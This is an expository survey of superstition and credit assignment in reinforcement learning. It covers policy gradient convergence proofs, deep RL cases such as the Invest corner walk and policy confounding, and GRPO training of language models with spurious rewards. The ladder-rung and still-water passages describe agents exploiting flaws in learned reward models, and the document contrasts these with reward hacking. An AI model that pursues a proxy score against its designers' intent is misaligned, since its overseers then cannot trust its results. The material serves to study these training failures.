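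Mei and colleagues proved that a rule is guaranteed to find the best action only if its committal rate is 1 or less for every worse action. Their proof assumes a single situation with a fixed set of actions, positive rewards without noise, one best action, and an agent that learns only from actions drawn from its own policy. The natural policy gradient fails this condition, as does a normalised version that rescales the update according to the size of the gradient, and either may settle permanently on any action. A low committal rate does not guarantee success, because a rule that never changes the policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

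When the agent knows the exact average update, the shortfall in reward shrinks exponentially under the faster rules, but only in proportion to 1/t under the ordinary policy gradient. Mei and colleagues showed that this advantage is limited when an agent learns from its own samples. Unless it has outside information about which action is best, it cannot both be certain of finding that action and have a chance of settling on an action faster than 1/t.

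They suggest this explains a familiar problem, where the same program succeeds with one random seed and fails with another. Two widely used methods, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), build on the natural policy gradient. The theorem does not prove that either method locks in, because it does not account for features such as PPO's limits on how far an update can move the policy.

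Mei and colleagues recommend running the program several times and keeping the best result. If one run in five fails, three independent runs will all fail only once in 125 attempts. Repeating runs helps only when failure lowers the score, so it cannot remove a habit like idle spinning under the constant charger.

Another remedy, from Chung and colleagues, is to draw actions from a separate distribution that keeps trying all of them and to correct the updates for the difference. The natural policy gradient then converges on the best action with any bounded baseline, provided that rewards are bounded, one action is best, and the smallest probability of trying any action shrinks more slowly than 1/√t.

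### Noisy rewards, small batches and large steps

For the ordinary policy gradient, a single formula shows what makes the drift worse. Suppose spinning and standing still bring the same rewards on average, with mean μ and variance σ², and the robot averages N independent trials before each update. The variance of the change in the lead is then

4π(1 − π) × (α²/N) × [σ² + (μ − b)²]

The best baseline removes only the last term. If the charger works at random half of the time, σ² is 0.25 and the best baseline is 0.5, which reduces the expression in square brackets from 0.5 to 0.25. This halves the variance, but the robot still drifts because some spins happen to coincide with a charge and others do not.

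Larger batches help because lucky and unlucky trials partly cancel out. Under the constant charger, a single trial moves the probability of the chosen action from 0.50 to 0.73, but with batches of eight a typical first update moves it only to about 0.59. Batches help less once the policy strongly favours one action. If the robot spins 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of its batches of eight contain only spins. This is why the lock-in results of Mei and colleagues still hold for batches of any fixed size.

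Step size matters because doubling it quadruples the variance but only doubles the effect of a real difference in reward. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies this trade-off in a model where learning happens continuously instead of in separate steps. He believes the model is a close approximation but has not proved it. Suppose that spinning costs the robot an amount Δ and that the rewards have a variance of 1. Lattimore's equations for two actions imply that the probability of the robot ever reaching a point where it spins at least 99 per cent of the time is

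99^(−Δ/α)

This probability is about 0.01 per cent if the step size is half the reward lost by spinning, about 1 per cent if the two are equal, and 63 per cent if the step size is ten times the loss. A step size of 0.1 would therefore be fairly safe when spinning reduces the reward by 0.3, but not when it reduces the reward by 0.01. Lattimore reports that Baudry and colleagues found a similar threshold in 2025 for learning in separate steps.

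### Recovery, given enough time

Williams thought that a simple two-action learner with always-positive rewards and no baseline would have some chance of settling permanently on the worse action. But Chung and colleagues later proved that, under the ordinary softmax policy gradient with two unequal actions, the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1 whatever the baseline. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) extends the guarantee to more actions and noisy rewards, with a small constant step size.

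*Small steps no more* (2025) then proved that the rule finds the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, not just small ones. The proof first uses the 1/t series to show that the agent can't repeat a single action forever. The theorem assumes a single situation, a finite number of actions, bounded rewards, and no two actions with the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proved a similar result, under further assumptions, for policies in which actions share parameters.

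An agent that is guaranteed to succeed eventually can still fail for a very long time. *Small steps no more* includes a simulation with four actions whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly found the best action. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a step size of 100 was still far from it, as were three of the ten at 1,000. These runs had come to choose a worse action almost every time, and their updates had become tiny. Another run at a step size of 100 did find the best action after a long period with little progress. But a developer who stopped training after a million steps could not tell whether a stuck run would eventually recover.

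The theorem also excludes the constant charger, because spinning and standing still give the same reward. The researchers believe the result holds without this restriction, but that would not rule out superstition, because every policy is optimal when all actions give the same reward. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) has a similar limitation. It bounds the sum, over all of training, of the squared probabilities of the worse actions. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest difference in average reward, so it grows without limit as that difference approaches zero.

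### A useful action with a useless addition

Superstition may be hardest to avoid when the useless movement accompanies a useful one. Suppose one of the robot's actions is to press a button, which earns a reward of 1. Another is to spin and then press it, which earns 0.99 because spinning uses a little energy. Its many other actions earn nothing.

Early in training, both ways of pressing the button do much better than average, so the rule strengthens whichever one the robot uses. Suppose that by chance the robot now presses the button directly 30 per cent of the time and spins first 40 per cent of the time, for an average reward of about 0.70. With a step size of α, the next update raises the preference for pressing directly by 0.091α on average, and the preference for spinning first by 0.118α. Spinning first earns slightly less reward, but the robot does it more often, so its lead grows.

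By the time the other actions have become rare, the robot may almost always spin first. It then has to learn from a reward difference of only 0.01, and it rarely tries the better action. Lattimore writes that the policy gradient "picks a winner" at random between the two near-equal actions. He proves that in situations like this one, the expected loss grows in proportion to the length of training unless the step size is at most roughly the square of the difference. For a difference of 0.01, the step size would have to be about 0.0001, whereas 0.01 might be small enough with only two actions. The proof assumes that only the two best actions have noisy rewards and that the number of actions grows with the logarithm of the training time. Lattimore suspects that three actions would not be enough to produce the effect.

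He also gives a step size small enough to guarantee learning in his model. For a difference of 0.01 and a million steps of training, it is about 0.0000004. At that rate, the average updates would change any preference by at most about 0.1 over all of training, so the robot would avoid the superstition mainly because it learned almost nothing. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), also by Lattimore, proves a similar guarantee for learning in separate steps. Both guarantees require the difference to be greater than zero, so no step size satisfies them if spinning does not reduce the reward.

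## Deep reinforcement learning in games and simulations, 2018 onward

Most of the proofs about policy gradients concern an agent with a few actions in a single situation. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the agent's policy, its values or both, so the agent can learn from inputs as complex as the pixels of a game screen. The network responds similarly to similar screens and can ignore details that seem to make no difference. This makes learning practical, but it also gives the agent many more things to wrongly associate with a reward, including its own position.

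### A walk to the corner

The classic report of superstition in a deep reinforcement learning agent is by Bontrager and colleagues. They tested programs on four "deceptive" games, in which the most obvious rewards lead away from the best policy. Their agent waited in a far corner for a reward that would have come anyway.

In one of these games, Invest, the player starts with no points and collects a few coins. It can then invest points by walking onto any of three bankers. The banker takes the points, disappears, and returns with a larger sum after a fixed number of ticks, the steps of the game's clock.

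| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay | Profit per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 ticks | 0.07 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 ticks | 0.13 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 ticks | 0.06 |

The best plan is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible until time runs out. The payments do not depend on where the player waits.

Bontrager and colleagues trained their agents with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a widely used algorithm in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the value of the current screen. After every five steps, the algorithm adds the rewards from those steps to the critic's estimate of later rewards, then subtracts the critic's earlier estimate as a baseline. It uses the result, called the advantage, to make the actor's recent actions more or less likely, as in REINFORCE.

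Five steps is a short time in this game. Investing with the green banker loses the agent 3 points immediately, and the 5 points arrive long after the algorithm has processed that loss. The agent can therefore learn to invest only if the critic learns to assign a high value to the screen just after an investment.

Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents from different random starting points, for five million frames each. At first the agents ran into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. Then they learned to avoid the immediate loss and stopped going to the blue banker, which had the longest delay, then the red, and finally the green, which had the shortest. Later they went back to the green banker.

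All five agents ended up with the same routine. Each agent collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to a corner on the far right and waited. When the banker returned, the agent ran back, invested again and went back to its corner. Some agents always used the top corner, and others always used the bottom one.

An agent that waited beside the banker could have invested again sooner. If the walk took 20 ticks each way, for example, each round would last 50 ticks instead of 30, and the agent would make 40 per cent fewer investments.

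The agents averaged 69.6. Bontrager and colleagues compared them with six planning programs, which try out moves on a model of the game before choosing one. The best planner, Return42, averaged 190.12, but the other five scored between 1 and 17.53, so the learning agents came second out of seven. The walk can explain only part of the gap to Return42, because the agents also ignored the red banker, who offers twice the green banker's profit per tick.

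### A superstition or a timer

Bontrager and colleagues assumed that the agent had wandered off after an early investment and happened to be in the corner when the payment arrived. It would then have learned that investing and then touching the corner tile brings a reward. Payments kept arriving while it stood there, so there was little pressure to change its behavior. The researchers compared the agent's behavior with that of Skinner's pigeons.

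Under the rules of the game, waiting in the corner did not cause the reward. It is less certain that an early coincidence created the habit. Bontrager and colleagues inferred this from training scores and videos of the agents playing. They did not report where the agents were when they received their first rewards, or what happened when a trained agent had to wait somewhere else.

The split between top and bottom corners suggests that chance had some influence. But all five agents chose the far right of the board, which is odd if the location was accidental. An agent that moves at random for 30 ticks will usually still be fairly close to the banker, so at least some agents would be expected to wait nearby. The agents were no longer moving at random by this stage of training, so their shared preference for the far right does not rule out an accident. The argument resembles Timberlake and Lucas's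 objection to Skinner that the birds' rituals were too alike to have arisen by chance.

Another explanation is that the walk measured time. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the agent's walk to the corner took roughly as long as the green banker's delay. If the agent stands still after investing, the screen looks much the same after one tick as after 29. In the usual version of the set-up they used, the network receives only the last few frames and has no longer-term memory. If the agent walks, its position shows how long it has been waiting. The critic can then assign higher values to squares further along the route and pass credit back step by step to the investment.

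This would explain why the agents went to the same side of the board but not the same corner, since both corners are a long walk from the banker. Bontrager and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that agents on a larger board might also have learned to use the slower bankers, because they could have found a place that matched the longer delays.

The timer explanation has a weakness too. The banker's absence shows that a payment is coming, though not when, and this might be enough for the critic to learn that investing is worthwhile. Training new agents with a countdown on the screen could test the explanation. If the walk is a timer, these agents should rely on it less.

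Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, recalls a circuit designed by simulated evolution. One of its logic gates was not connected to the rest of the circuit, yet the circuit did not work properly without it. The corner walk could likewise have been necessary, even though it looks useless. A trained agent would receive its payment wherever it stood, but an agent that had never walked away might not have learned to invest.

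There seems to be no published replication of the corner walk, so it remains a plausible but unconfirmed case of superstition.

### Pigeons that remembered by moving

Psychologists had faced the same uncertainty about animals. Staddon and Simmelhag noted that animals in experiments with timed rewards showed "mediating" behaviour while they waited.

In *Delayed Matching in the Pigeon* (1959), Blough trained four pigeons to remember whether a light was flickering or steady. The light appeared on a panel for one second. After a delay of up to ten seconds, two keys lit up, one flickering and one steady, and the bird got grain if it pecked the key that matched the panel. All four birds filled the delay with repetitive movements like those Skinner had described.

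Two of the birds each made the same movement whichever light they had seen. One pecked at the top of the panel and the other at or around the left-hand key. They chose correctly about 90 to 95 per cent of the time with no delay, but only 60 to 70 per cent of the time at their longest delays, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The other two birds made a different movement for each light. After a flickering light, one of them backed away from the keys and slowly waved its head. After a steady light, it pecked rapidly at the top of the panel. At its best, this bird chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time even after a ten-second delay. If it switched from waving to pecking during a delay, it almost always chose the steady key, which was wrong.

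When Blough opened the box to photograph this bird, its accuracy at long delays fell to chance. After he closed the box, it pecked in much the same way after both lights, and its accuracy stayed low for about 35 sessions. Then it developed two distinct kinds of pecking and became more accurate again.

Blough suggested that the movements had begun as superstitions. A bird might by chance wave its head slightly more often after a flickering light. The waving would then carry some information about which light the bird had seen. A bird that used this information would earn more food, which would strengthen the waving. He wrote that once the movements guided the bird's choices, they "cease by definition to be 'superstitious'", because they increased the rate of reward.

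The choices of Blough's pigeons changed with their movements in several ways, which is good evidence that the birds relied on those movements, although Blough did not make a bird perform the wrong movement to see whether it then chose the wrong key. There is no similar evidence for the agents in Invest. If agents invested less when they could not walk to the corner, the walk would be useful in the same way as the pigeons' movements. Two of the pigeons had only one movement, which is a reason not to assume that every ritual during a delay helps the animal remember.

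### Habits that work only on the usual path

Even if the corner walk began by accident, that doesn't explain how it could last in an agent that had seen so many other situations. Part of the reason may be that a trained agent's behaviour shapes its data. If the agent always walks to the corner after investing, it will always be there when payments arrive, so its recent experience will contain no payments received elsewhere.

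In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) gave a general account of this problem, which they called policy confounding. It occurs when an agent's usual policy creates a correlation between its observations and its rewards, and the correlation disappears when the agent departs from that policy.

The main example is a grid puzzle called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to remember it while traveling to the far end of the maze, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. It always knows where it is. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal that matches the signal, loses 1 point for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 points for every step.

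Early in training, the agent has to remember the signal until it reaches the far end, where it chooses a goal. As it learns the shortest routes, it starts moving up immediately after a green signal and down immediately after a purple one. The two routes don't overlap, so its location now shows which signal it received. An agent on the upper route can go to the green goal without remembering the signal.

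Suau and colleagues then tested the agents in a maze with ice in the middle that made agents on the upper route slip to the lower one and vice versa. An agent that had received a green signal would end up on the purple route, and if it relied on its location, it would go to the purple goal. The route after the slip was also possible in the original maze, but the trained agent had stopped using it.

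Their formal definition compares two quantities. A representation, Φ(s), is the part of the state s that the network takes into account, which here might be only the agent's location. The policy π confounds the representation if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left-hand side is the reward that follows when the agent reaches that location by its usual policy. On the right-hand side, "do" means that someone sets the location directly, so we must consider every history the agent could have had there. The agent always earns 1 at the green goal under its usual policy, but it might earn or lose 1 if someone put it there without regard to the signal. The definition also covers cases where the two sides predict different next states instead of different rewards.

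To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues changed green to purple in an agent's memory and measured how much its choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, this edit had a strong effect near the end of the upper route, where the agent had to pick a goal. That effect then gradually disappeared, while the effect at the start of the maze grew.

The experiments used two algorithms to train agents. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method, learns only from what the agent does under its current policy. Deep Q-Network (DQN) stores experiences in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them after its policy changes. The tests covered the Frozen T-Maze and two other puzzles, and each was repeated with ten random seeds.

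In all three puzzles, PPO agents at first improved on both the original and altered versions. Once they committed to a particular route, their scores on the altered version fell, although they still did well on the original. DQN agents did well on both versions, even long after finding the best route.

In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN did well when its replay buffer held 100,000 experiences, but its score on ice fell when the buffer held only the latest 10,000, nearly all of them from similar policies. DQN agents with the small buffer still coped with the ice if they kept choosing actions at random on 10 per cent of steps. PPO agents also coped when random moves replaced 20 per cent of their actions during training. But this kind of noise was not enough in another puzzle, Key2Door, in which the agent has to fetch a key before it opens a door.

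Policy confounding is not in itself superstition, because moving towards the green goal really does earn the reward. The agent's mistake is to rely on its location instead of the signal. Policy confounding is a form of causal confusion, like the robot's reliance on a wall lamp to tell when its charger had power, except that the agent's own behaviour creates the misleading correlation. The same process could still preserve a superstition, as it may have done in Invest.

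Suau and colleagues stressed that their puzzles were simple and that they had not measured how common the problem is in realistic settings, but they collected earlier results that seem to show it. In Atari games without randomness, for example, agents could score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. Other agents had learned to use background clouds or the game's timer to decide what to do, because these changed in step with their progress and so indicated where they were. In Invest, the agent may instead have used its position to tell the time.

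### The same puzzles in 2025

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) used the same three puzzles to compare agents that learned from advantages with agents that learned from raw action values, which have no baseline. He found that the baseline affects whether agents form these habits.

His version of Key2Door is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent can see its location and whether it has the key. Reaching the door earns 1 point with the key and nothing without it, and the agent loses 0.01 points per step. In training, the agent always starts near the key, so it usually has the key by the time it reaches the cell next to the door. In the test, it starts in that cell without the key. If it has learned to choose its actions from its location alone, it heads for the door instead of going back for the key.

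The table gives the advantage of moving towards the door from this cell for an agent that estimates the baseline from its location alone.

| How often the agent makes the best move | How often it has the key at this cell | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Moving towards the door has a raw value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, however good the policy is. When updates use raw values, the many successes keep strengthening the habit of moving towards the door, and failures without the key don't weaken it because their update is 0. If updates use advantages instead, the rare failure has a large effect and routine successes have almost none.

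PPO agents that learned from advantages did well in both the original and altered puzzles, while those that learned from raw action values did badly in the altered ones. Suau reports similar results for REINFORCE. Larger batches helped the agents without a baseline in Key2Door and in Diversion, where a barrier forces the agent off its usual row, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

These results seem to contradict the earlier ones, because PPO normally uses advantages and had failed in 2023. Suau suggested that the failure came from a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread before updating the network. This can turn tiny advantages for routine successes into large ones. When he added this step in Key2Door, the agents again failed the test.

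This was a useful check of the mechanism, but not an independent replication, because Suau also led the 2023 research and used the same puzzles. He draws no conclusion about more complex tasks and notes that advantages do not guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes.

More varied experience might not always be enough to correct a worse policy. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trap in which a network's best possible representation of its data keeps such a policy in place. In small two-step models, the trap lasted even though the agent kept visiting the relevant states. Changing the agent's training data and how the network fitted that data improved performance on some public tasks, but this does not prove that the same trap had caused the poor performance there.

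### A cheetah on its back

Early luck can also leave an agent with a poor habit that does affect its reward. Irpan describes an agent that controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards. Its designers rewarded it for speed and hoped it would learn to run, but in one training run it learned to move along on its back.

Irpan offered a "best guess" at how this happened. While moving at random, the agent received more reward for falling forward than for standing still, so it learned to fall forward consistently. It then learned that a burst of force while falling produced a backflip, which brought slightly more reward. Once it was regularly landing on its back, learning to push itself along from there was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

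The cheetah's pushing produced the reward, so it was not a superstition. If the cheetah had lain still, it would have earned nothing. Its habit was bad only compared with running, which it had not learned to do. Nor was it a reward hack, since the designers wanted speed and the agent had found a poor way to achieve it. Irpan regards cases like this one as much more common than reward hacking, and blames them on the difficulty of deciding how much to explore.

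The cheetah resembles the robot that kept turning because it had tried turning first, but its habit is harder to break. The robot only needed to try standing still a few times, whereas the cheetah would have to get up, balance and take several good steps before running earned more reward than sliding on its back. Most random attempts would probably slow it down.

In Irpan's other example, a simulated two-part arm was supposed to reach for a target, but its network's initial settings happened to apply nearly maximum force at every joint. The arm spun wildly, and the agent would have had to take several well-chosen steps to slow it down before it could learn anything else. The spinning was useless, but it does not meet the definition of superstition because it came from the network's initial settings and not from a reward.

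### Still water and the top of the ladder

In the cases so far, the designers wrote the reward themselves. They can instead train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two recorded runs a person would prefer. The agent then learns to maximise the reward model's score, so any coincidence that skews the reward model's predictions can affect the agent.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied reward confusion with a set of grid tasks. In some, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and becomes still when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, the water becomes still only at the goal. A reward model trained on these recordings may therefore learn to reward still water, and an agent can then earn a high score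 by stopping anywhere.

The recordings came from an almost random policy, an expert policy and one in between. Chen and colleagues limited unsuccessful runs to 10 per cent of the total, because people collecting real data would try to avoid costly failures. This left few examples of still water away from the goal.

In the version of the task with dangerous lava cells, the standard method earned an average true reward of 8.70 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.83. The spread was large because the agent learned the real goal in some runs and the false one in others. Chen and colleagues also tried a new method, which selected the recordings whose rank would be most informative for the reward model and ranked them from best to worst. It averaged 17.65, with a standard deviation of 1.97.

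In a further test with 25 runs of each method, the standard method failed six times and the new one twice, a difference that could still be due to chance. More data also helped the standard method, but some runs still failed when the number of comparisons was raised from 300 to 900. It needed 1,500 to become as consistent as the new method.

An agent that stops early to keep its water still is not superstitious, because stopping does raise the score it learns from. The mistake is in the reward model, which treats a sign of success as part of the goal. This is again causal confusion, but here the agent can learn perfectly from its reward and still do the wrong thing.

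A learned reward can also produce behaviour that resembles a pigeon's ritual. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The reward model gave points for reaching the top rung, because success seemed likely from there, and the agent stayed on the rung indefinitely, even though the ladder is useful only as a way to the key.

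In the game Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and seldom jumped up to catch him. The walking earned no points in the game, but it did earn reward from the reward model, which apparently gave credit for almost catching the suspect. Someone who saw only the game's score might have mistaken the walking for a superstition.

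## Language models trained with one reward for a whole answer

A language model being trained on mathematics questions often receives its only reward after the last word of its answer. The credit-assignment problem is much like the one for Minsky's chess program, because training has to adjust hundreds or thousands of separate choices using a single number.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the policy gives a probability to every token that could come next. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. In one common form of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward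 of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is an outcome reward, so a correct answer earns 1 even if the reasoning before it was irrelevant or wrong.

### Eight answers to one question

A popular method for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. It is a policy gradient rule like REINFORCE, and its baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives an advantage:

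advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, note that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The step that solved the problem therefore gets the same credit as a remark next to it. An eligibility trace would instead give more credit to the last tokens.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and three are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Now suppose that an irrelevant phrase happens to occur in two of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. Its total is

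1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77 ≈ +1.81

The update therefore makes the phrase more likely, although the phrase did nothing to make the answers correct. The eight advantages always add up to zero, so the advantages of the five answers without the phrase total −1.81, and the update also makes leaving the phrase out less likely.

The phrase could just as easily have occurred, by chance, in answers that received low rewards. The table shows what can happen to an irrelevant phrase that occurs in three of the eight answers.

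| Correct answers among the three with the phrase | Total advantage for the phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.32 | 18% |
| 1 | −0.26 | 54% |
| 2 | +1.81 | 27% |
| 3 | +3.87 | 2% |

The average of these totals, weighted by their probabilities, is zero.

### When the errors cancel

If the phrase is unrelated to correctness, its gains and losses tend to offset each other over many groups. After 100 groups like this one, chance typically moves its total up or down by about 15, while a phrase that really helped, gaining 0.5 per group on average, would gain about 50. After only four groups, chance typically moves the total by about 2.9, which is more than the 2 that the helpful phrase would gain on average.

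Comparing answers to the same question removes one source of error. If the model uses a phrase mostly on easy questions, the phrase will often appear in correct answers, but answers to those questions without the phrase will often be correct too.

The errors do not cancel if the phrase regularly accompanies something useful. Suppose four of the eight answers use a good method and introduce it with the phrase. Three of these four are correct, compared with one of the other four. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect answer −1, so the phrase gains 3 − 1 = 2. It will keep gaining in every similar group, just as the robot's useless spin kept gaining credit when it always came with the button press.

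A phrase that became common through early luck can also become practically permanent. Once all eight answers contain it, its advantages sum to zero, so GRPO neither strengthens nor weakens it until the model happens to leave it out.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If only one of eight answers is correct, everything in it gets an advantage of about +2.65, compared with about −2.65 if it is the only wrong one. A harmless phrase that happened to be in the only wrong answer therefore becomes less likely, which could produce an avoidant superstition. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

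Some versions of GRPO also divide each answer's contribution to the loss by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training does little to discourage useless remarks in long wrong answers.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

In the summer of 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* what happens when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. They used GRPO to train several open models on mathematics questions, with 16 answers per question. Their main subject was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Before training, it solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much it improved after 300 training steps with different rewards.

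| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing: the computer rewarded half of all answers at random | 21.4 |
| Any final answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward resembles Skinner's feeder because it didn't depend on what the model wrote. Shao and colleagues point out that the result can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct, because most of the penalised answers would then be correct too, and the two effects should cancel.

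The model gained 15 to 20 points whether each answer had a 70, 50, 30 or 0.1 per cent chance of reward, though it took longer at some probabilities than others. With no rewards, the model did not change.

Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, by contrast, generally stayed the same or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, a harder American competition. The questions in that edition are newer than any of the models. The correct reward had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

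Shao and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, even though it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were correct 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for answers in prose. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Averaged over the rewards, questions on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58 per cent of the improvement.

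The researchers also changed the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training. When they rewarded only boxed answers that contained no Python, the reward no longer helped. But rewarding wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores when they excluded Python, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

### How noise can have a direction

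With random rewards, the average advantage is zero, so GRPO should push the model in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the direction they observed to clipping, which PPO also uses.

GRPO uses each batch of answers for several updates. After the first, the model no longer gives a token the same probability as it did when it wrote the answer. GRPO therefore keeps track of the ratio

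ratio = new probability / old probability

and ignores updates that would push the ratio further outside a set range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 in these experiments. Inside the range, random gains and losses cancel on average. Above it, GRPO ignores gains but still applies losses, which lower the token's probability. Below it, GRPO ignores losses but still applies gains.

The effect of clipping depends on the token's old probability. If that was 0.02, the range runs from 0.016 to 0.024, and a few updates can move the token's probability above or below it. If it was 0.85, the range runs from 0.68 to 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, clipping never pushes this token down, but it will push the token up if its probability falls below 0.68. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

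Three experiments tested this explanation by removing clipping in different ways. With clipping, random rewards reliably produced more code and higher scores. Without it, the average score did not improve. One experiment switched clipping off, and its separate runs changed in different directions, with some reaching high scores by chance. The other two used each batch for one update instead of eight. Their runs were stable, but they also had only an eighth as many updates, which may partly explain why they changed so little.

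Each unclipped run changed in a different direction by chance, as Skinner expected of his pigeons. The clipped runs are closer to what Timberlake and Lucas saw, because training strengthened a habit the model already had instead of one picked out by the random rewards.

Writing code was useless during this training by the test of replacing the action, since the model would have received just as many random rewards for prose. Code still helped on the mathematics test, which did not use random rewards. Strengthening the same kind of habit can also be harmful. One OLMo 2 model already wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, although it was right only 21 per cent of the time with code and 40 per cent without. If clipping explains the increase in code, the habit grew mainly because it was already common, which fits the definition of superstition less closely than a habit that grew because rewards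 happened to follow it.

### Reasoning or memory

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. Language models first learn by predicting text from collections that include much of the public web, where MATH-500 problems appear with their solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6 per cent of them. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a benchmark released after Qwen, neither model could complete any of the problems.

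Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, using five-step calculations in one experiment and ten-step calculations in another. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The comparison is imperfect because the correct reward measured how close the answer came on a graded scale, while the random reward was still 0 or 1.

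Wu and colleagues accept that clipping strengthens likely tokens, but they think the likely tokens on MATH-500 are memorised answers. On the ten-step calculations, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, so its clipping range was 0.4 to 0.6, and clipping had no strong tendency to raise it.

Memorisation explains some of the evidence less well. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which it could not do by recalling memorised answers. However, it stops writing code when the same problem is told as a different story. The model may have memorised some individual answers and also a way of solving problems that appear in a familiar form.

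The model's starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a model said to reason better after training should at least beat what it could do before training with a standard prompt. In Shao and colleagues' own tests, replacing the usual instructions with Latin placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent, while training with random rewards had raised it to 70.8. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without the formatting normally used for conversations, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level.

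Code, memory and formatting could each explain part of the improvement. In each case, the random rewards would have brought out something the model could already do, since they contained no information about mathematics.

### Later disagreement about clipping

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues disputed both main explanations. They calculated an upper limit on the clipping effect and concluded that the effect was too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model more predictable by concentrating probability on fewer answers, but this alone does not improve the answers. They also reported gains from random rewards in models from the Llama and QwQ families, which contamination of Qwen's training data could not explain. They instead proposed an explanatory model based on the mismatch between the rewards and the correct answers.

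By contrast, Oertell and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell's team attributed the reported gains to features of the training method and to how researchers had measured performance. When gains are small, runs are unstable and starting scores depend on the prompt, two careful teams could easily reach different conclusions.

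*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the effect inside the network and describes particular layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. To find these layers, the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could have learned to solve some of those questions, so the results are weaker evidence of memorisation.

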